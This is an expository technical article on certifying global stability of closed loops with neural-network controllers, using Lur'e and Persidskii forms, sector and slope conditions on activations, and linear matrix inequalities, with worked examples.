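# Lur'e and Persidskii conditions for certifying the global stability of neural networks in control

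## The closed loop and its two standard forms

Control theory studies how to make a physical system behave as desired by measuring it and using the measurements to correct it. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and the device or program that computes the corrections the controller. For a drone, the plant is the airframe with its motors. Its state consists of position, velocity and tilt, and its input is the motor thrusts. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays at rest, such as a hover at a fixed height. A basic requirement for any controller is that the loop return to equilibrium after a disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

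A trained neural network can serve as the controller. Such a network may do well in every simulated run, but Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) point out in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simulation offers no formal guarantee of stability. Each run covers a single starting state, and a guarantee has to cover infinitely many.

Two bodies of theory, named after the Soviet researchers Lur'e and Persidskii, can certify the global stability of the closed loop because neural networks have a simple structure. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a fixed scalar function, the activation, to every entry of the result. One entry with its activation is a neuron. Common activations are tanh and the ReLU, which returns max(0, v). Apart from the activations and the biases,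 the network is linear. If the plant is linear too, the whole loop is, up to the constants, a linear system with scalar functions attached.

### Stability and how to prove it

The closed loop is $x' = F(x)$, where $x'$ is the rate of change of the state $x$. An equilibrium $x_*$ satisfies $F(x_*) = 0$. It is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it. A stable equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable if all trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of it converge to it, and globally asymptotically stable if all trajectories do. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it.

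A one-state example shows the difference between local and global stability. Let the plant be $x' = x + u$, which is unstable without control, and let the controller be a single neuron, $u = -2\tanh(x)$. Near zero, $\tanh(x) \approx x$, so $x' \approx -x$ and the state returns to zero. But the magnitude of $u$ never exceeds 2, while the plant's drift grows with $x$. The two balance at $x \approx \pm 1.915$. The region of attraction is the open interval between these values, and the state diverges from any start beyond them, so the stability is only local. The two extra equilibria are enough to rule out global stability, since a trajectory that starts at one of them never leaves it.

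With one state, the sign of $x'$ shows whether the equilibrium is stable. With more states, the standard tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function $V$ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. For $x' = -x$, take $V = x^2$. Then $V' = 2xx' = -2x^2$, which is negative except at zero, so the equilibrium is stable, and we can show this without solving the differential equation. To prove global stability, $V$ must also grow without bound as the state moves away from the equilibrium in any direction.

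For a linear system $x' = Ax$, the natural candidate is $V = x^\top P x$ with P symmetric, whose derivative is $x^\top(A^\top P + PA)x$. V proves stability if P is positive definite (meaning $z^\top P z > 0$ for every non-zero z) and $A^\top P + PA$ is negative definite. Both conditions are linear in the unknown entries of P, so they are called linear matrix inequalities, or LMIs. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1993) describes LMIs as convex problems that have closed-form solutions in a few special cases and can be solved efficiently by numerical methods in general. Given A, a solver either returns a P or reports that none exists.

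A solution is a certificate: once found, it proves stability. Failing to find one proves much less. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This system is stable, since the second state decays by itself and the first then follows. Yet $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ cannot prove this, because its derivative $-2x_1^2 + 8x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$ equals +4 at the point (1, 1), where the squared distance to the origin grows before it shrinks. With $V = x_1^2 + 5x_2^2$, the derivative is negative everywhere except at the origin, which proves stability.

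This difficulty does not arise for linear systems, because a stable linear system always has a suitable P. It remains for loops with activations for two reasons. First, the solver searches only one family of functions V, and a stable loop may have no Lyapunov function in that family. Second, the usual conditions rely on only a few properties of the activation, such as its graph lying between two lines, so they must guarantee stability for every function with those properties. Control theorists call this absolute stability. The test therefore fails if any such function makes the loop unstable, even one nobody would use as an activation. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) uses "absolute" in the same sense for contraction, a related property under which any two trajectories approach each other.

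### The Lur'e form and the Persidskii form

A Lur'e system is a linear system in feedback with scalar nonlinear functions:

$$x' = Ax + B\varphi(Cx).$$

The matrix C forms the signals that enter the nonlinear functions, φ acts on each signal separately, and B feeds the results back into the state. In discrete time, the next state $x^+$ replaces $x'$, and V must decrease at every step.

Persidskii's original form has no separate linear part:

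$$x' = Af(x), \qquad f(x) = (f_1(x_1), \dots, f_n(x_n)).$$

Each component of f depends on one state only. Efimov and Aleksandrov (2021), in *On analysis of Persidskii systems and their implementations using LMIs*, work with a larger class that adds a linear term and allows several different functions of each state, $x' = A_0x + \sum_j A_j f^j(x)$. The generalized Persidskii form goes one step further and puts weights inside the functions:

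$$x' = A_0x + \sum_{j=1}^{M} A_j f_j(W_j x).$$

In *On annular short-time stability conditions for generalized Persidskii systems*, Mei, Efimov and Ushirobira (2022) use this form and give continuous-time recurrent neural networks as an example. In *ControlSynth Neural ODEs*, Mei, Zheng and Li (2024) add an input term and train the resulting system as a model of physical dynamics.

The last form is a Lur'e system with its columns sorted into groups. Set

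$$A = A_0, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & \cdots & A_M \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 \\ \vdots \\ W_M \end{pmatrix}, \quad \varphi = \begin{pmatrix} f_1 \\ \vdots \\ f_M \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiply out: $B\varphi(Cx)$ is exactly the sum of the terms $A_jf_j(W_jx)$. For the scalar system $x' = -x + 2\tanh(x) - x^3$ this gives A = −1, B = (2, −1), C a column of two ones, and φ the pair (tanh, cube). In the other direction, a Lur'e system whose φ acts entry by entry is a generalized Persidskii system with M = 1. Pouladi (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-Driven State Estimation for Generalized Persidskii Systems*, writes the class with stacked B and C from the start, and apart from a delay and a disturbance term nothing on the page separates it from a Lur'e system. It also follows that adding more terms to the sum makes a model wider and never deeper. M subnetworks of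 this kind amount to one hidden layer containing all their neurons.

Work on Lur'e and Persidskii systems mostly concerns the same equations, but uses different assumptions and different candidate Lyapunov functions $V$. Lur'e theory typically assumes that the graph of each nonlinear function lies between two lines through the origin. It starts from the quadratic $x^\top Px$ and often adds integrals of the nonlinear functions. Work on Persidskii systems starts from a sum of these integrals, each with a positive weight, and may assume only that each function has the same sign as its argument.

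The grouping does carry some information, however. If tanh(x₁) and x₁³ both appear in the loop, their product is never negative, because both have the sign of x₁. Efimov and Aleksandrov include such products in their LMI to make it less conservative. In the stacked Lur'e form, the two signals appear as separate entries of φ, and an analyst who treats them as unrelated loses this information.

Lur'e and Postnikov published on the stability of control systems with one nonlinear element in 1944. Guiver and Logemann (2025), in *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough*, place this work at the beginning of nonlinear control theory, along with the false but productive Aizerman conjecture. The conjecture was that a loop is stable for every nonlinear function between two lines if it is stable for every linear gain between them. Barbashin used sums of integrals as a Lyapunov function in 1961,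 and Persidskii extended the result in 1969. The recurrent networks that Hopfield introduced in 1982 have the same structure, so researchers applied the theory to neural networks during the 1980s and 1990s. Interest in the theory returned from about 2020 with controllers trained by deep learning.

### Pulling the activations out of a controller

A network with several layers does not look like $B\varphi(Cx)$, because its activations sit inside one another. Yin and colleagues separate them with some bookkeeping. Their controller has ℓ layers:

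$$w^0 = x, \qquad w^i = \varphi(W^iw^{i-1} + b^i), \qquad u = W^{\ell+1}w^\ell + b^{\ell+1}.$$

First, give the input of every activation a name, $v^i = W^iw^{i-1} + b^i$. Next, stack all the inputs into one long vector v and all the outputs into another, w. What remains is linear, and one matrix N holds all of it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = N \begin{pmatrix} x \\ w \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \varphi(v).$$

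The entry 1 accounts for the biases. A small example is a one-state plant $x' = -x + u$ with a ReLU controller that has two neurons in its first layer and one in its second.

$$v_1 = x + 1, \quad v_2 = -x, \quad v_3 = 2w_1 + w_2 - 1, \quad u = -w_3 + 4.$$

Reading off the coefficients row by row gives

$$N = \left(\begin{array}{c|ccc|c} 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 4 \\ \hline 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{array}\right).$$

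The top row produces u and the other three produce v. The first column multiplies the state, the middle block multiplies the activation outputs, and the last column holds the biases. Substituting u into the plant closes the loop:

$$x' = -x - w_3 + 4, \qquad v = Cx + Dw + b, \qquad w = \varphi(v),$$

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

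This is a Lur'e system with an additional matrix D, the feedthrough, which feeds activation outputs directly into activation inputs. D is nonzero for any controller with two or more hidden layers. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022), in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design*, note that much of the Lur'e literature sets D to zero to simplify its proofs, which limits the results to networks with one hidden layer. The generalized Persidskii form has the same limit because the argument of each $f_j$ is a linear function of the state. The example above does not fit this form once its second layer takes input from its first.

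A simpler way to avoid feedthrough is to treat the entire network as the nonlinear function φ. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) does this for loops with delays, using two fixed gains to bound the network. This keeps the form simple, but it requires computing the bounds first and discards all other information about the network's interior. Isolating the neurons retains more of that information but gives a larger matrix problem.

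### When the feedthrough equation has one solution

With feedthrough, $v$ appears on both sides of $v = Cx + D\varphi(v) + b$, so the equation can have several solutions or none. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron that takes its own output as input, $w = \max(0, 2w + q)$. This equation has two solutions, $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, when $q = -1$, and none when $q = 1$, because $2w + 1$ exceeds $w$ for every $w \ge 0$.

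When the equation for y has several solutions or none, a closed loop can have several trajectories from one state, or a trajectory that ends in finite time. Guiver and Logemann study the scalar system $x' = -x + f(y)$, $y = x + f(y)$, with $f(y) = y(1-y)$ for y between −1/2 and 1/2 and constant outside that interval. Starting from x = 1/4, one valid trajectory stays at 1/4 forever, while another reaches zero at time ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and stays there. The function f has bounded slope, which would guarantee a single solution in an ordinary differential equation, so the non-uniqueness comes from the feedthrough. In a second example of theirs, the trajectory stops at time ln 2 with the state still bounded, because the equation for y no longer has a solution. Asking whether every trajectory converges makes little sense until each initial state has exactly one trajectory, defined for all future time.

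*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) calls a network well-posed if the implicit equation has a unique solution for all inputs and biases. A useful sufficient condition comes from Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*. Suppose the slope of the activation between any two points lies between 0 and 1, as it does for tanh and ReLU. If some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

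$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda$$

positive definite, the equation has exactly one solution for every input. The uniqueness half of the proof takes a few lines. Let two solutions share the same x, with differences Δv and Δw. Subtracting the equations gives Δv = DΔw. The slope bound gives $\Delta v_i\Delta w_i \ge \Delta w_i^2$ for each neuron. Multiply the i-th of these by the positive weight $\lambda_i$, add them up, and the result is $\Delta w^\top\Lambda(D - I)\Delta w \ge 0$. The matrix condition makes the left side negative unless Δw = 0, so the two solutions coincide. The weights $\lambda_i$ are multipliers: non-negative numbers, chosen by the solver, with which known inequalities about the activations enter an LMI. Most of the stability tests for neural loops use the same device.

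Even for the three-neuron controller above, the choice of weights matters. With Λ = I the matrix is not positive definite, but reducing the third weight to 1/2 makes it so. Guiver and Logemann's results include a cruder condition, that the slope bound times the norm of D be below 1. This condition also fails, since D has norm √5 ≈ 2.24.

But this network needs no such condition. Given x, we can compute $v_1$ and $v_2$, apply the ReLU, compute $v_3$ from the results, and apply the ReLU again, so every value is uniquely determined. The same holds for any feedforward network, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. With the neurons in layer order, D has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, and El Ghaoui and colleagues observe that this guarantees a unique solution for every activation that acts entry by entry, whatever its slope. For slopes between 0 and 1, the LMI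 also holds if its weights shrink fast enough from each layer to the next.

Well-posedness is no longer guaranteed once signals can travel in a loop without passing through the state. This happens when the network has connections from later neurons back to earlier ones, which put nonzero entries in the upper part of D. It can also happen with a feedforward controller if the plant's measured output responds instantly to its input, because the controller's output then immediately affects its own input. El Ghaoui and colleagues warn that a feedback connection of two well-posed models need not be well-posed.

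### Biases and the moved equilibrium

The matrix conditions for stability assume that the equilibrium is at the origin and that the activations are zero there. Biases break both assumptions. So does an activation such as the sigmoid, which equals 1/2 at zero, but this can be fixed by subtracting 1/2 and moving the constant into the biases. In general, finding the equilibrium and measuring all signals relative to their equilibrium values restores both assumptions.

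In the three-neuron example, rest requires u = x. Trying x > 0, the first neuron outputs x + 1, the second outputs 0, and the third outputs 2x + 1, so u = 3 − 2x and the equilibrium is $x_* = 1$. The activation inputs there are $v_* = (2, -1, 3)$ and the outputs are $w_* = (2, 0, 3)$. Now define deviations $\tilde x = x - 1$, $\tilde v = v - v_*$ and $\tilde w = w - w_*$. The constants cancel and the loop becomes

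$$\tilde x' = -\tilde x - \tilde w_3, \qquad \tilde v = C\tilde x + D\tilde w, \qquad \tilde w_i = \varphi(v_{*,i} + \tilde v_i) - \varphi(v_{*,i}).$$

The matrices are the same as before. The activations have changed:

$$\tilde\varphi_1(s) = \max(-2, s), \qquad \tilde\varphi_2(s) = \max(0, s - 1), \qquad \tilde\varphi_3(s) = \max(-3, s).$$

All three functions vanish at zero, as the theory requires, but the same ReLU has become three different functions. The second stays at zero until its input exceeds 1. After the shift, a test can no longer rely on all neurons sharing one activation or on special properties of the ReLU at zero. The shift preserves slope bounds, so a function whose slopes lie between 0 and 1 still has slopes in that range.

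Because this loop has a single state, its stability can be checked directly. Multiplying out gives $x' = 3 - 3x$ for x ≥ 0, $x' = 3 - 2x$ for x between −1 and 0, and $x' = 5$ for x below −1. The rate is positive to the left of 1 and negative to the right, so every trajectory converges to 1, and this equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. The loop would be a reasonable test case for any stability condition meant to handle two layers and biases.

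The shift requires knowing the equilibrium. For a trained network, this means solving the equilibrium equations numerically, and the solution changes whenever the plant's parameters or a steady disturbance change. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues note that a controller that acts on deviations also needs the steady-state input, which engineers seldom know exactly. Their controller accumulates the error between output and target over time, so it does not need that value.

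### The two-neuron loop

A loop with two states and two neurons is small enough to work by hand and still rich enough to separate good tests from weak ones. The plant is $x' = -x + u$, with two states that decay independently if left alone. The controller is $u = W\tanh(x)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & w \\ -w & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the number w sets the strength of the feedback. Written out,

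$$x_1' = -x_1 + w\tanh(x_2), \qquad x_2' = -x_2 - w\tanh(x_1).$$

The controller has one hidden layer with identity input weights, output weights W, and no biases or feedthrough. In Lur'e form, the loop has A = −I, B = W and C = I. In generalized Persidskii form, it has $A_0 = -I$, M = 1, $A_1 = W$ and $W_1 = I$. The same equation also describes a recurrent network of two neurons with no plant, so any result for the loop also holds for that network.

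For positive w, a positive $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ up and a positive $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ down, so the state rotates around the origin. A negative w reverses the direction of rotation. At an equilibrium, $x_1 = w\tanh(x_2)$ and $x_2 = -w\tanh(x_1)$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_1 = -w\tanh(w\tanh(x_1))$. The right side has the opposite sign to $x_1$, so both states must be zero, and the origin is the only equilibrium for every w. Near the origin, tanh(x) is almost x, and the linear approximation has eigenvalues −1 ± iw, so small disturbances spiral inward, decaying at the same rate however strong the feedback.

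That establishes local stability for every w, but not global stability. The squared distance $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, cannot be used to prove global stability when feedback is strong, because it can increase. With w = 10, at the point (3, 1), $x_1' \approx 4.6$ and $x_2' \approx -11.0$, so the squared distance grows at about 5.8 per unit of time.

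## What must hold for the activation functions

A proof of global stability for the two-neuron loop must use some property of tanh. If one neuron returned −s for an input s and the other returned s, the loop would be linear with eigenvalues −1 + w and −1 − w, which makes it unstable for w > 1. The matrix tests are for absolute stability, so they rely on a few inequalities that tanh satisfies, not on its formula. Stronger inequalities allow fewer functions, so more loops pass the tests.

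In what follows, f is a scalar activation with input s, and f(0) = 0, if necessary after subtracting a constant.

### The assumptions and what each one buys

The weakest assumption in common use is the sign condition,

$$s\,f(s) > 0 \quad \text{for all } s \neq 0.$$

Efimov and Aleksandrov assume the sign condition, $s f(s) > 0$ for every non-zero s, without limiting how fast f grows, so s³ qualifies as well as tanh. The condition makes the integral of f from 0 to s positive for every non-zero s, which is why a weighted sum of such integrals can serve as a Lyapunov function. It also excludes functions that stay at zero over an interval, such as the ReLU. The loop $x' = -f(x)$ converges to zero from every starting point if f satisfies the sign condition, but if f is the ReLU, every negative state is an equilibrium. Efimov and Aleksandrov remark that the weaker condition $s f(s) \ge 0$ is enough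 if a separate argument rules out additional equilibria.

The sector condition places the graph of f between two lines through the origin. The function lies in the sector [α, β] if

$$(f(s) - \alpha s)(\beta s - f(s)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } s.$$

For the sector [0, β], f(s)/s stays between 0 and β. The sign condition is almost the sector [0, ∞), so the sector [0, β] adds a finite upper bound. This bound matters when the feedback pushes the state away from the equilibrium, as in $x' = -x + b f(x)$ with b > 0. The sign condition alone allows f(s) = ks with k > 1/b, for which the state diverges, so it is not enough to prove stability for any positive b. If f lies in the sector [0, 1], then x f(x) is at most x², the derivative of x² is at most −2(1 − b)x², and the loop is globally stable for every b below 1.

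A slope restriction concerns pairs of points on the graph:

$$\alpha \le \frac{f(s) - f(t)}{s - t} \le \beta \quad \text{for all } s \neq t.$$

The fraction is the slope of the chord between the two points. If α = 0, the function is monotone, meaning that it never decreases. Setting t = 0 gives the sector condition with the same α and β. The converse is false because a sector does not limit the slope, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. For example, f(s) = s(1 + sin s²)/2 lies in the sector [0, 1], but it oscillates faster and faster as |s| grows, and its slope takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values.

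The growth condition is about the far ends of the graph:

$$\int_0^s f(r)\,dr \to \infty \quad \text{as } s \to \infty \text{ and as } s \to -\infty.$$

A proof of global stability needs a Lyapunov function V that grows without bound in every direction. If V consists of integrals and one of them levels off, the set of states with V below some value can extend to infinity. In a loop with several states, one state can then grow without bound while the others shrink, even though V keeps decreasing.

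Efimov and Aleksandrov handle such functions by adding the quadratic term $x^\top P x$ to the integrals and requiring it to grow in the directions where the integrals do not. V can also stay flat when weights sit inside the functions, because each integral then depends on one weighted sum of the states and stays constant along any direction in which none of these sums change. Mei and colleagues therefore include the weight matrices in the same requirement in their work on short-time stability.

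A strictly increasing f with f(0) = 0 satisfies two of the other conditions. Its value f(s) has the same sign as s, and its integral from 0 to s grows at least linearly in |s|, because f(s) > f(1) > 0 for s > 1 and the same argument holds on the negative side. Tanh therefore satisfies the growth condition although it is bounded, and its integral, ln cosh(s), approaches a straight line on each side.

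### Seven common activations

The table lists the tightest closed intervals for each function. Sigmoid and softplus are nonzero at zero, so the table uses shifted versions. Unshifted softplus is positive everywhere, so it violates the sign condition for every negative input. In the GELU row, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Activation | Sign condition | Sector | Slopes | Monotone | Growth condition |
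|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(s) | yes | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | yes | yes |
| shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) − 1/2 | yes | [0, 1/4] | [0, 1/4] | yes | yes |
| ReLU, max(0, s) | only s f(s) ≥ 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | yes | fails for s → −∞ |
| leaky ReLU, max(as, s) with 0 < a < 1 | yes | [a, 1] | [a, 1] | yes | yes |
| softplus, ln(1 + eˢ) − ln 2 | yes | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | yes | yes |
| SiLU, s/(1 + e⁻ˢ) | yes | [0, 1] | [−0.100, 1.100] | no | fails for s → −∞ |
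| GELU, s Φ(s) | yes | [0, 1] | [−0.129, 1.129] | no | fails for s → −∞ |

SiLU and GELU look harmless in the sector column. Both have the form s times a number between 0 and 1, which puts them in [0, 1] and satisfies the sign condition. To find the slopes of SiLU, write σ for the sigmoid and differentiate:

$$f'(s) = \sigma(s) + s\,\sigma(s)(1 - \sigma(s)).$$

The slope of SiLU has its extremes where s tanh(s/2) = 2, with a minimum of about −0.0998 at s ≈ −2.40 and a maximum of about 1.0998 at s ≈ 2.40. SiLU itself falls from zero to about −0.28 as s increases from −∞ to −1.28, then rises. The slope of GELU is Φ(s) + s Φ′(s), with extremes at s = ±√2. As s → −∞, the integrals of SiLU and GELU from 0 to s approach π²/12 ≈ 0.82 and 1/4, respectively.

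Published lists of activation function properties need checking. Fazlyab and colleagues state that all commonly used activations are gradients of convex functions. For a scalar function this means non-decreasing, but SiLU and GELU decrease for some inputs. They also give the slope range [0, 1] for the exponential linear unit (ELU), equal to s for s ≥ 0 and a(eˢ − 1) below, for every a > 0. This holds only for a ≤ 1, because the slope just left of zero is close to a. Their slope range [0, 1] for the sigmoid is correct but four times wider than necessary. For the loop $x' = -x + b f(x)$ with f the sigmoid, stability can be proved only for b < 1 using [0, 1], but for b < 4 using [0, 1/4].

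### Why a non-zero equilibrium needs a monotone activation

When biases move the equilibrium away from zero, a neuron with resting input $v_*$ acts on deviations through the shifted function $\tilde f(s) = f(v_* + s) - f(v_*)$. The ratio $\tilde f(s)/s$ is the slope of the chord of $f$ between $v_*$ and $v_* + s$. If $f$ is slope-restricted to [α, β], every chord has a slope in that range, so $\tilde f$ lies in the sector [α, β] for every $v_*$. A sector condition on $f$ bounds only the chords that start at the origin, so it guarantees this only when $v_*$ is zero.

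With SiLU, this gap can make a loop unstable. For the plant $x' = -x + u$ with the controller $u = -20 f(x)$, where f is SiLU, the sign condition makes the derivative of x² at most −2x², so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. With a bias added, $u = -20 f(x) - 6.4$, the loop has equilibria at about −6.13, −2.39 and −1.01. The middle one is unstable because SiLU has a slope near −0.1 there, which the weight −20 turns into positive feedback. If f were non-decreasing, the right side of $x' = -x - 20f(x) - 6.4$ would be strictly decreasing in x, so every trajectory would converge to a single equilibrium, whatever the bias.

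An analyst can still handle SiLU by taking its slope range, [−0.0998, 1.0998], as the sector, which is valid around every equilibrium. With this sector, the loop $x' = -x + b f(x) + c$ is provably globally stable for b between about −10.0 and 0.91, whatever the constant c. For a monotone function with slopes in [0, 1], the loop is stable for every b below 1. The value b = −20 in the example necessarily lies outside the SiLU range. If the equilibrium is known, the analyst can compute the chord slopes from that point alone, which may give a narrower sector.

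Comparing two trajectories raises the same issue, since the reference point then moves. In *ControlSynth Neural ODEs*, Mei and colleagues want any two trajectories of their model to converge to each other. If ξ is the difference between the trajectories, each activation contributes a term f(W(x + ξ)) − f(Wx) to its dynamics. They assume strictly increasing activations so that this term has the same sign as Wξ. They add that non-decreasing functions such as ReLU would also work if the conditions were changed.

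### From a sector to a matrix inequality

A solver cannot search over functions, but it can work with quadratic expressions. Take the loop $x' = -x + b w$ with w = f(x) and f in the sector [0, 1], and try V = x². Its derivative is

$$V' = -2x^2 + 2b\,xw.$$

If w were an arbitrary number, V′ would be positive for some x and w whenever b ≠ 0. For b = 1/2, the pair x = 1, w = 3 gives V′ = 1. No function in the sector can produce this pair, because f(1) is at most 1. The sector condition w(x − w) ≥ 0 excludes it, since the left side equals −6 there.

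To use this, multiply the inequality by 2λ, with λ ≥ 0, and add it to V′:

$$V' + 2\lambda w(x - w) = -2x^2 + 2(b + \lambda)xw - 2\lambda w^2.$$

For every pair (x, w) that the loop can produce, the added term is non-negative, so V′ is at most the right side. If the right side is negative for all (x, w) other than (0, 0), then V′ is negative along every nonzero trajectory. This happens when (b + λ)² < 4λ, and λ = 2 − b satisfies the condition for every b < 1. For b = 1 the condition becomes (λ − 1)² < 0, which no λ satisfies. The test should fail here because the class includes f(s) = s, which gives $x' = 0$, so the state never returns to zero. The failure does not rule out stability for a particular function in the class, such as tanh, for which $x' = -x + \tanh(x)$ is globally stable.

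Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. It replaces the condition "negative wherever these quadratic expressions are non-negative" with "negative everywhere after adding them with non-negative weights". The second condition implies the first. With a single constraint the two are equivalent under mild assumptions, but with several the second can be harder to satisfy, so this step can make the test somewhat conservative.

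For a Lur'e system $x' = Ax + Bw$, $v = Cx$, with every neuron in the sector [0, β], each neuron supplies the inequality $w_i(\beta v_i - w_i) \ge 0$ and has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. Collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ and take $V = x^\top P x$. Adding the weighted inequalities gives the condition

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB + \beta C^\top \Lambda \\ B^\top P + \beta \Lambda C & -2\Lambda \end{pmatrix} \prec 0,$$

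where ≺ 0 means negative definite. The unknowns are P and Λ, and they enter linearly, so this is an LMI. Λ is diagonal because each inequality involves one neuron only. The sector's finite upper edge produces the block −2Λ. Under the sign condition alone, the inequality would be $w_i v_i \ge 0$ and that block would be zero, which would force PB + CᵀΛ to vanish exactly and would leave only a semidefinite condition. In the one-state loop this means λ = −b, so b cannot be positive, in agreement with the direct argument above.

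Yin and colleagues use the same technique in discrete time, with separate sector bounds for each neuron and all signals measured from the equilibrium. They multiply the LMI on both sides by the vector of deviations in x and w. This shows that the change in V over one step, plus the weighted sector terms, is at most −ε times the squared distance to the equilibrium. Since the sector terms are non-negative, V decreases.

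Any other quadratic inequality that the activations satisfy can be added to the sum. Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, replace a trained network with a smaller one and prove a bound on the error. They turn several properties of the activations into inequalities with multipliers, including slope restrictions, boundedness and some properties specific to ReLU. They note that each additional property describes the function more closely and often makes the result less conservative. Fazlyab and colleagues, who bound a network's output over a set of inputs, also use the fact that all neurons share the same activation function. For two neurons i and j, the points $(v_i, w_i)$ and $(v_j, w_j)$ lie on the same graph, so the slope restriction applies to the chord between them. This gives n(n − 1)/2 more inequalities for n neurons.

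Only some of these inequalities help prove global stability. V′ is zero at the equilibrium, so an added term that is positive there would make the sum positive, and the solver must set its multiplier to zero. The boundedness inequality for tanh, (1 − w)(w + 1) ≥ 0, is unusable for this reason, since its left side equals 1 at w = 0. Shared-activation inequalities can also be unusable when neurons rest at different points. In the three-neuron ReLU controller with equilibrium inputs (2, −1, 3) and outputs (2, 0, 3), the chord between the first two neurons has slope 2/3, strictly inside [0, 1], and the left side of their inequality equals 2 at equilibrium. The chord between the first and third neurons has slope 1, an endpoint of the interval, so the left side of their inequality is zero at equilibrium, which makes it usable. When all neurons rest at zero, as in the two-neuron loop, the inequality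 for every pair is usable.

### Bounded networks and unstable plants

The boundedness of tanh does not help the LMI, and for some plants it makes global stability impossible. A network with tanh or sigmoid neurons in its last hidden layer and a linear output layer has a bounded output. Its size never exceeds the sum of the absolute output weights plus the absolute bias. Call this bound M and let the network control the plant $x' = x + u$. Whenever x > M, the rate $x'$ is at least x − M, which is positive, so

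$$x(t) \ge M + (x(0) - M)\,e^t.$$

A state that starts beyond M never returns to the origin. Larger weights move the boundary of the region from which states do return, but they do not remove it. For example, doubling the weight in the controller −2 tanh(x) from 2 to 4 moves the boundary from ±1.915 to about ±3.997.

The argument carries over to plants $x' = Ax + Bu$ of any size. Suppose A has a real eigenvalue μ > 0, and let q be a vector with $q^\top A = \mu q^\top$. Then $z = q^\top x$ satisfies $z' = \mu z + q^\top B u$. If the input term never exceeds m in size, z grows forever once it passes m/μ. Complex eigenvalues with positive real part also cause unbounded growth, with oscillation. No controller with bounded output can avoid this, even if it has memory. An exercise in *Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) gives the general result that bounded inputs can steer every state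 to zero exactly when A has no eigenvalue with positive real part and the plant is controllable, meaning that unbounded inputs could steer it between any two states.

The same limit applies to feedback. In *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994) construct bounded controllers that globally stabilize every linear plant with no eigenvalue of positive real part, provided that linear feedback could stabilize it without input limits. One of their constructions is a network with one hidden layer. Morin, Murray and Praly (1998) state that feedback can globally stabilize a controllable linear plant under input limits if and only if no eigenvalue has positive real part. Eigenvalues on the imaginary axis are therefore allowed. For example, the plant $x' = u$ has eigenvalue 0, and $u = -\tanh(x)$ stabilizes it globally.

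These results establish that a suitable bounded network exists, but not that training will find one or that a particular LMI will certify it. They also show, before any solver runs, that a global test must fail if the plant has an exponentially growing mode and the controller's output is bounded. In that case, one can certify at most a region of attraction.

### When every neuron is off

An unbounded activation removes that obstacle. The two-neuron ReLU controller

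$$u = -2\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, -x)$$

equals −2x, so the plant $x' = x + u$ becomes $x' = -x$ and is globally stable. A test that knows only that each neuron lies in the sector [0, 1] will nevertheless reject this loop. The zero function also lies in [0, 1]. If both neurons returned zero for every input, the controller would do nothing and the state would grow. Since the test has to cover every function in the sector, it has to cover this one.

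The sector [0, β] contains the zero function, which reduces a general Lur'e system to $x' = Ax$, so A must be stable by itself. The LMI includes this requirement because its top left block, $A^\top P + PA$, must be negative definite for the whole matrix to be. If the controller consists only of a network, A is the plant's own matrix, and the test can only succeed if the plant is stable without control. The strict sign condition is slightly more lenient because it excludes the zero function. It still admits f(s) = εs for every small ε > 0, so A cannot have an eigenvalue with positive real part, but A can be zero, as in $x' = -f(x)$ and in Persidskii's original form.

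For the plant $x' = x + u$, the test rejects both the tanh controller −2 tanh(x) and the ReLU pair, but for different reasons. The tanh loop diverges from starting states far from zero. The ReLU loop is stable, and the test fails because it does not use the fact that one of the two ReLUs is always on when the state is nonzero. Constraints that hold only for ReLU can supply this kind of information.

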